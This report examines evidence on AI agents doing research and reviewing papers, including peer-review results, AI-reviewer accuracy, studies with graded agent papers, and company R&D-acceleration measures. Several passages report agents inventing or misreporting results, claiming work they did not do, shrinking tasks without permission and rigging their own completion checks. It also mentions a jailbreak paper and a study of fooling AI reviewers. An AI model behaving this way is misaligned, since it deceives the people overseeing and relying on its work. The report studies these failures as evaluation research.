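People chose which papers the reviewers saw, though nobody edited them. The system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and about 20 more after Yamada and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for more applied ideas. They chose three of the roughly 40, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor who does this well contributes to the research. The researchers also acknowledge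 that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If three typical workshop submissions each had an independent 70 per cent chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent, and on average about two would get in. One acceptance out of three, after all this selection, therefore does not show that the system's papers were as good as the workshop's usual ones, though it does show that the system can sometimes write a paper that passes. The researchers reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

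They also examined the code behind the successful paper and found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can do well on repeated examples by remembering them, so the overlap is a serious flaw in a paper about coping with new combinations. According to Yamada and colleagues' summary, which does not mention the overlap, the workshop reviewers asked for a clearer rationale, other types of network and more realistic tasks.

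Some other mistakes were visible in the manuscript. One caption gave a wrong interpretation of a result, and one figure contradicted the text about which of two networks did better. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 misidentified that part. Another reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence level that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

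### How much does an acceptance prove?

Reviewers are unreliable judges of human papers too. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured this by sending some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or roughly a quarter. In 2021, according to Lu and colleagues, one committee rejected 52 per cent of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 17 per cent of those that the other rejected.

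A committee was about 2.8 times as likely to accept a paper if the other committee had accepted it than if the other had rejected it (48 per cent against 17). Acceptance is therefore real but fairly weak evidence of quality, and it is weaker still when nobody knows how many papers a developer submitted. A company that submits five weak papers, each with a 17 per cent chance of acceptance, has about a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.83⁵) of getting at least one accepted, and it can then announce that its system has passed peer review.

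Sakana AI's researchers disclosed all three submissions and say they tried no other venue. Other developers' successes are harder to interpret. Intology, the company behind one of the speedrun benchmarks, announced in 2025 that its system Zochi had a paper accepted by the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language processing. The paper presents a method for getting language models to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. ACL's main conference is much more selective than the ICLR workshop, so this is the more impressive result. Intology says that people made the figures, formatted the citations and made minor fixes. If so, Zochi did most of the research, but we can't tell from a single acceptance how many projects failed.

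Carl, a system from the company Autoscience, had a higher success rate. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three of four papers by Carl passed double-blind review for a conference in April 2025. The amount of human input varied between papers, however, so the three acceptances do not all measure the same thing.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system of six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that worked on four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents drifted from the planned method when it became difficult and declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth idea became a published paper, which on its own would have given readers a much better impression of the system.

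That paper appeared at Agents4Science, a conference in October 2025 where AI systems were the main authors and also reviewed the papers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first of its kind. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, AI reviewers passed 80 of the 315 submissions, and the organisers then chose 48 with help from human reviewers. The acceptance rate was about 15 per cent, but this is not a success rate for agents working alone, because people could be co-authors. One of the three award-winning papers investigated whether an agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

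### How good are AI reviewers?

Human reviewers are too slow and scarce to grade hundreds of agent papers, so developers have started using AI reviewers. The reviewer in The AI Scientist follows the NeurIPS guidelines. It writes five separate reviews of a paper, then acts as a senior reviewer, reading all five and deciding whether to accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's real ones, using balanced accuracy:

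balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) / 2

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because conferences reject most submissions. A program that rejected everything would match the AI reviewer's 65 per cent accuracy on the older papers in the test, but the program's balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | AI reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, papers from 2025 |
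|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that was accepted | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| Accepts a paper that was rejected | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |

The model's training data ended before the 2025 papers appeared, so it could not have memorised the decisions on them. The drop from 69 to 66 per cent is within the margin of error, which suggests that contamination had little effect.

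Lu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it accepts far more papers. If a conference would accept 30 of 100 papers, then at the 2025 rates the AI reviewer would accept about 61, including 25 of those 30. A human committee would accept about 26, including 14 of the 30. So only 41 per cent of the AI reviewer's choices would match the conference's, compared with 55 per cent of the committee's. However, only about 13 per cent of the AI reviewer's rejections would be mistakes, compared with 21 per cent of the committee's. The AI reviewer would therefore be more useful for screening out weak papers than for certifying good ones.

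An earlier comparison was also less favourable to the AI reviewer than it seemed. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that on 500 ICLR papers, the AI reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. But an average of several reviewers contains less noise than a single score, so almost anyone's scores will correlate better with it. If every pair of reviewers has a correlation of r, then one reviewer's correlation with the average of k others is

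r · √k / √(1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.14 and three other reviewers, this is about 0.21, which is slightly higher than the AI reviewer's 0.18.

These tests used papers written by people. Lu and colleagues then graded papers that The AI Scientist had written with a range of models, and newer models earned higher scores. Newer models probably do better research, but they also write better, and a reviewer who reads only the finished paper will find it hard to tell better research from better writing.

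### What the code and logs reveal

In MLR-Bench, agents work on 201 open-ended research tasks drawn from workshops at leading machine-learning conferences. Chen, Xiong and colleagues found that coding agents produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of cases. PaperBench's judge can compare a submission with a detailed rubric, but a reviewer of a new paper has to notice problems without one.

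Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University looked for subtler misconduct in two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. The researchers tested whether the systems chose convenient benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics, or ran several experiments and reported only the best result. They found several of these faults. Selective reporting is especially hard to spot in a manuscript, because every number may be genuine. The group found that the faults were much easier to detect with access to the code and logs than from the paper alone.

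*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, measured how common such faults are. Three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 computer science fields, 117 in total, at about $9 per paper. Each paper was reviewed in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool calibrated to ICLR's ten-point scale, read only the manuscript. The three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files.

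| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

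Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers seem competitive. Their score of 5.45 falls between the averages the same tool gave to human papers that ICLR had accepted (5.59) and rejected (5.34). But the tool barely distinguishes good papers from bad. Its averages for the accepted and rejected papers differ by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' averages for the same papers differed by 1.52.

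The tool's written comments were less favourable to the agents than its scores. Zhang and colleagues read every review and decided whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept. By this measure, even before anyone looked at the code, the tool recommended accepting only 41 per cent of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52 per cent of the human papers that ICLR had rejected and 76 per cent of those it had accepted.

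The lower scores in the table's second row could reflect the change of reviewers as well as their access to the code. The pattern across fields is better evidence of what that access adds. The Stanford tool scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher in fields that needed a graphics processor than in fields that didn't, while the reviewers with code and logs found almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in well-known fields such as computer vision, but that the experiments there are more likely to go wrong.

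The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13.2 per paper, and often invented results for experiments it had not run. Codex planned an average of only 5.7 and usually reported them honestly, but many of its papers were small pilot studies. More hardware did not help Codex, whose average score on the graphics-processor topics went from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated them on eight H100s.

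Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. This judgment is more subjective than their counts of mismatched numbers, because they had read the AI reviews and knew that agents had written the papers. They also did not inspect the files behind human papers in the same way. Some human papers would surely fail the same checks, but we don't know how many, so it is hard to say how much less reliable the agents are.

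*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment that measures the value of access more directly. The experimenters plant errors in an agent's paper, and machine-learning researchers look for them. One group has the code but no AI tools, while another also has AI agents that can help audit the work. The experimenters can then count how many of the planted errors each group catches.

### The alphaXiv experiment

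The largest collection of agent papers comes from alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers that have not yet been through peer review). Between August and November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies there. Most had one lead agent from literature review to publication. People chose the broad topics, models and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and criticised each other's work in 229 chat rooms. More than 40 researchers published the results as a preprint in November.

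*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that two AI models scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without being told which were which. The main result was that the models rated the agents' papers as more rigorous than the human ones but less novel.

| Quality, out of 10 | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
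|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes the study's description of the novelty and significance scores as "text-based LLM ratings". If the judges also assessed rigour from the text, the agents' two-point lead is hard to trust, because many failures of rigour are visible only in the code. The agents on alphaXiv also reported negative findings as often as positive ones. That is good practice, but it may also have raised their scores, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave papers credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not.

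Tests that involved running the code were much less favourable. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes 156 cases in which important criticisms led to a check of the code and data. The main conclusion changed in 77 of them. These cases had already attracted serious criticism, so this share can't be used to estimate the error rate for all 936 studies, but it does mean that many papers had serious errors that reading alone had not settled. One laboratory's agents set up their own journal, whose AI reviewers reran the experiments and caught flaws that text-only reviewers had missed.

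The small gap in the judges' scores understates the evidence that the agents' papers were less novel. Times Higher Education reports that 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers. The scores differed by only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, much as the Stanford tool compressed the gap between accepted and rejected papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. The laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, so some of the agents' new ideas may have had human help.

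## What happens when the question's own researchers grade the agent?

In the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, the agents worked on questions from the graders' own unpublished papers. The graders therefore knew the problems far better than a conference reviewer, who may spend only a few hours on a paper, often about a problem they have never worked on. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team, credits the idea to coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

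### Two questions without public answers

One question was how to control a language model's personas by changing its weights. It came from a group that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the Institute. Developers can already influence a persona with instructions, which are unreliable, or by retraining the whole model, which is expensive.

The other question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors, concerns prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. For example, a hospital could give TabPFN the records of past patients with known diagnoses, and it would predict the diagnoses of new patients without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones in a way that matters, the predictions get worse, and the hospital may not find out for months.

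The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has fallen. Standard tests for changes in data also react to harmless changes, such as a new way of encoding the same column, and an alarm that often goes off falsely is useless in a hospital. The agent also had to explain why its method suited these networks better than older kinds of model.

The authors wrote both questions without hinting at a promising approach. They also helped set budgets they thought would be enough to answer the questions.

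### Six days and $3,000

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each had $3,000 of model usage, separate credit for renting GPUs, a Linux computer and full web access. Each agent could check its remaining time and money at any point and hand parts of the work to subagents, other copies of the model with their own instructions and records.

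One subagent served as a reviewer. It received only the finished paper and a review form based on the one for NeurIPS, the conference the human authors had submitted to. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues made a trial run on each question with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The agents settled on an approach too soon, so for the main runs the researchers required each agent to explore for 48 hours before it started writing, unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

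The researchers intervened three times, apart from routine help such as supplying login details:

- They patched a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's session. The patch restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files, which happened five times in the personas run and 14 times in the TabPFN run.
- They extended the deadline from 120 to 144 hours. Both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewers rated a "weak reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time.
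- They asked for a clearer rewrite, because the first versions were almost impossible to follow.

None of this help told the agents anything about how to answer the questions.

### Two rejections

The authors scored the papers on a form like the one NeurIPS reviewers use.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
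| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the personas paper, the agent trained models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and treated each resulting change in the weights as a direction in a space of traits. Africa saw no principled reason for choosing those five traits, and the results did not hold when the agent expanded the set to ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Since it had also trained the models on text typical of the trait, a high count might show only that they had learned the vocabulary. The paper also acknowledged that, at equal capacity, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique that adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs.

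The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the network, found that none worked well as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example", because a few failures can't rule out every other signal, though he agreed that the ones it had tried don't work, which matched his own experience. The agent recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions, but Nguyen pointed out that other researchers had already published essentially the same method. The alarm also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.76 to 0.60. AUROC is the chance that the alarm ranks a randomly chosen harmful change above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.

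Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

### What the agents did well

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle that needed a person.

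Africa and Nguyen were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought their first hypotheses were reasonable, with many resembling the researchers' own early ideas. This is encouraging, but a plausible hypothesis is weak evidence of research ability. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an earlier test in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. The advantage disappeared once experts had carried out both sets of ideas.

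The personas agent also made a small discovery that interested Africa. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the records of their model calls and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against those claims, even though they could have tried to win over their AI reviewers with an exciting false one. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. In the one security lapse, an agent saved an access token in its code repository.

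### How the TabPFN run went wrong

The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It tested them on real tables, but with artificial changes to the data. A researcher who knew the standard for a NeurIPS paper would have wanted stronger tests before giving up on an idea. The agent had started with its most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left it with less interesting ideas.

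With more than 100 hours left, the agent decided to write a paper about its negative result, and it never seriously reconsidered. It could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The agents often used subagents for other jobs but rarely to start over.

The agent then went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". The reviews were often right. The last one included the objection that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which was also Nguyen's main criticism. But this objection appeared alongside many smaller ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of designing a stronger experiment.

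Both agents also relied too heavily on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, which recommended accepting early drafts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the same tool barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones.

The agent stopped work three and a half hours before the original deadline. Even after the extension, it had 59 per cent of its model allowance left. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 out of $3,000. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly.

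The agents also forgot instructions as the runs went on. Both papers went over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a prepaid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one used it. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some basic positive results.

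The researchers describe five separate failures by the agent: poor judgement of what counts as publishable, a lack of creativity in fixing problems, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of resources, and drift from instructions. The coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some attribute the agent's behaviour to a lack of creativity, others to faulty reasoning or an early belief that it couldn't give up.

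### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and the agent had to continue.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly and only a few hundred dollars to write the paper. The experiments were again too small, and the paper offered nothing new, had badly formatted figures and lacked appendices.

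The agent found and used a dataset with a real change, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

This run makes it less likely that the failures came from one faulty scaffold, but it is weaker evidence than the first two because the published author reviews cover only the papers by Opus 4.8. The judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same ways comes from the team that ran the study.

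### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the main runs, twelve coauthors predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, but individual estimates ranged from 10 per cent or less to 95 per cent. Two rejections are consistent with the median, because if each paper had an independent 30 per cent chance, both would fail 49 per cent of the time.

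The more specific predictions are more revealing. One person skipped the question about events during the runs, so some rows are out of 11.

| Event | Coauthors who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes, in both runs |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | Not found in the logs |
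| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers were too long |
| Misreporting an experiment | 4 of 11 | Only by subagents, and corrected |

The coauthors underestimated the agents' engineering ability but were largely right about judgement. Seven of the twelve had predicted that if the agents failed, it would mainly be for lack of creativity and judgement.

They also gave a median 60 per cent chance of a more modest success, in which an agent answers the question in a new and defensible way, or impresses the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. Whether this happened is debatable, because the reviewers liked parts of the work but neither agent answered its question.

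### Objections and replies

The researchers chose both papers and acknowledge that two is a very small sample. Their findings may not apply to research that needs less creativity.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Africa wrote in a side comment, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". One member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, was also an author of the human TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents' papers were unambiguously poor and that other experts can check the material. For now outsiders can check only the personas paper, because the work behind the TabPFN question is still unpublished. But the most serious criticisms don't depend on the graders preferring their own approach. Any competent reviewer could object to drawing a general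 conclusion from six failed attempts, as the agent's own AI reviewer did.

A better scaffold might have helped. Before the runs, eleven of the twelve coauthors had said that a stronger scaffold would or might fix a failure. A reader of the essay by AI as Normal Technology suggested that managing a budget and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The researchers reply that the TabPFN run had far more restarts than the personas run but failed in the same ways. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the trial runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

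OpenClaw can support a long project when the goal is clear. In an earlier test by the same team, an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), development took 45 minutes and cost $25, out of a total cost of about $1,000.

The human authors had much more time than six days and used far more computing power. The researchers respond that each agent had to answer only one question from the human paper, and that both agents left most of their model allowance unspent. This is a good answer to the complaint about money but a less convincing one about time, because nobody asked a human researcher to attempt either question in six days. Without that baseline, the study shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a person under the same limits.

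The agents also had to submit a paper, whereas a researcher with no good results after a week could say so and keep working. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards writing up a negative result, but they think a human would have changed course much earlier, while there was time to try something else.

Finally, some of the core team have publicly argued that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence any time soon. One of their arguments relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, then

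overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If half the work goes 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. A finding that agents can't do open-ended research would support this view, so the team had a reason to look harder for failures than for successes. They disclosed their position, recruited coauthors who disagreed with it and published those disagreements. For future studies, they want "adversarial collaborators", people with opposing views, on the core team.

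The researchers plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results seem to be public yet. Fable 5 may be hard to test fairly because Anthropic has limited its abilities in advanced AI R&D.

### Fifteen problems from national laboratories

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), a team based largely at Carnegie Mellon University, tried a method in *Into the Unknown* that takes less expert time than days of review. Scientists set the requirements in advance, and an AI judge checks whether the agents' work meets them. The team gave nine agents 15 open problems from ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories.

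The problems come mostly from the physical sciences, including plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. This makes them indirect evidence about AI R&D, although several involve training neural networks. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers. One wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate. Another wanted a better way to describe an atom's surroundings when predicting the forces on it.

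The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of requirements. Claude Opus 5 had drafted the list from the scientist's proposal, and the scientists made 112 edits across the 15 problems. Six problems came with eight H200 processors, and the others with an ordinary server. There was no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before its paper was complete.

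A paper had to pass three tests:

- Integrity: the paper is honest and matches its code and logs.
- Completeness: the agent has supplied everything the task asked for.
- Sufficiency: the result meets the scientist's standard for success.

None of the 135 papers passed all three. Only 21 passed the integrity test, one was complete, and none met every condition for success.

| Model | Integrity requirements met | Other requirements met | Papers that passed the integrity test |
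|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 of 15 |

The zero is partly due to strict marking, because a paper fails if it misses a single requirement. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 84 per cent of the time would meet all 20 only about 3 per cent of the time. Some requirements were about record-keeping, such as writing a dated plan before the final tests, and 128 papers had missing or inadequate files. When the pass mark was 90 per cent of the requirements, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the sufficiency test.

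Other failures are harder to excuse. The text did not match the code in 90 papers. Eighty-five papers reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, 68 claimed work the agent had not done, and 83 missed the scientist's targets.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity test on all 15 problems, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by the same model. The integrity test catches careless mismatches between a paper and its code as well as attempts to deceive, while Kirgis and colleagues looked only for attempts to deceive. Their main agent also had explicit instructions to check its subagents' work.

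Both studies found some of the same weaknesses in the agents' logs. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently, in 34 it noticed a problem but did not go back to fix it, and in 21 it reduced the task without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check that it had finished. The check reported that all 41 experiments were complete. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method for predicting atomic forces had missed a main target and did worse than the old method on three other materials, but wrote the paper anyway.

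More time didn't seem to help the agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked on a problem for 19.5 hours, whereas Inc. Russia gives a median of 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra. This gap mostly reflects the difference between the models, but even for the same model, longer runs did not meet more of the requirements.

### Does the AI judge agree with the scientists?

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed at least three of the four gradings. To check these grades, Lee and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to criticise three follow-ups each, without revealing which agent had written them. Lee's team then looked at whether the requirements covered each criticism and, if so, whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the same verdict.

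| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the requirements | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it close to your original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The judge was reliable on the scientists' stated goals but much less reliable on scientific merit. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The judge gave the paper full credit for its detailed comparisons with earlier methods.

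The check started from the scientists' criticisms, so it measured how often the judge found the same faults, but not how often the judge marked a requirement as failed when a scientist would have passed it. Such mistakes matter a great deal when one failed requirement is enough to reject a paper.

GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, which ranked first. The scientists reviewed papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but none by Astra, so only Astra's own grades support its lead.

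## What do AI companies measure in their own research?

AI companies can watch their own staff use agents to build the next model, which no outside benchmark designer can do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures from this work. The companies use these figures alongside benchmarks to decide whether a model has reached the AI R&D threshold in their safety frameworks.

### Three companies, three thresholds

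Anthropic's threshold is based on the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate anyone sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI's part in the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it crosses this threshold.

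Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI R&D. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

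Google DeepMind, by contrast, checks whether a model could fully automate any of its AI research teams. A company could double its pace of progress while every team still needed its staff, so a model might reach Anthropic's threshold but remain well below Google DeepMind's.

Each company has to use its test results to argue for a claim about pace, assistance or replacement, because none of these definitions is a benchmark score. That argument gets harder as models reach the maximum scores on the tests.

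### When the tests stop being reassuring

OpenAI used ten papers from PaperBench in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, and Google DeepMind used RE-Bench in its reports on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes CORE-Bench as saturated. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had stated in a system card that all its AI R&D evaluations were close to saturation.

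High scores can't show that a model remains below a threshold, so Anthropic used other evidence in its February 2026 risk report. The report based its argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D on unpublished internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found its support inadequate. It considered the survey weak evidence, and in an updated version of the review it cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate the research before fully automating it. That was a serious omission, because a company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI has less time to prepare for the next model, even if it still needs all of those researchers.

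### How OpenAI counts successful tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, examines the results of work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An agentic AI classifier looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

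Unlike a benchmark, this measure uses tasks that change every month, because they are whatever researchers happened to delegate. Nobody timed people on these tasks, whereas METR did so for many of the tasks behind its time horizon. Excluding unclear results can also distort the success rate. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

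OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes with help is still useful, but it saves less time than one a researcher can leave alone.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* gave estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour ones. The rates varied a great deal with the type of work:

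| Task | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users (inference) | 25% |

The rows on technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows a similar pattern in broader categories, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

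The rate for launching training runs is low, even though agents on PostTrainBench launch them routinely, probably because starting a run on a large company's own systems is much harder. PostTrainBench agents train one small model on one processor, and public benchmarks hardly test launching runs on company systems.

### What could raise the success rate besides better agents

According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. This alone could raise the overall success rate by a lot. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79 per cent of the time, and inference tasks, where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from about 36 to 57 per cent, even though the agents' success rate on each kind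 of task is unchanged.

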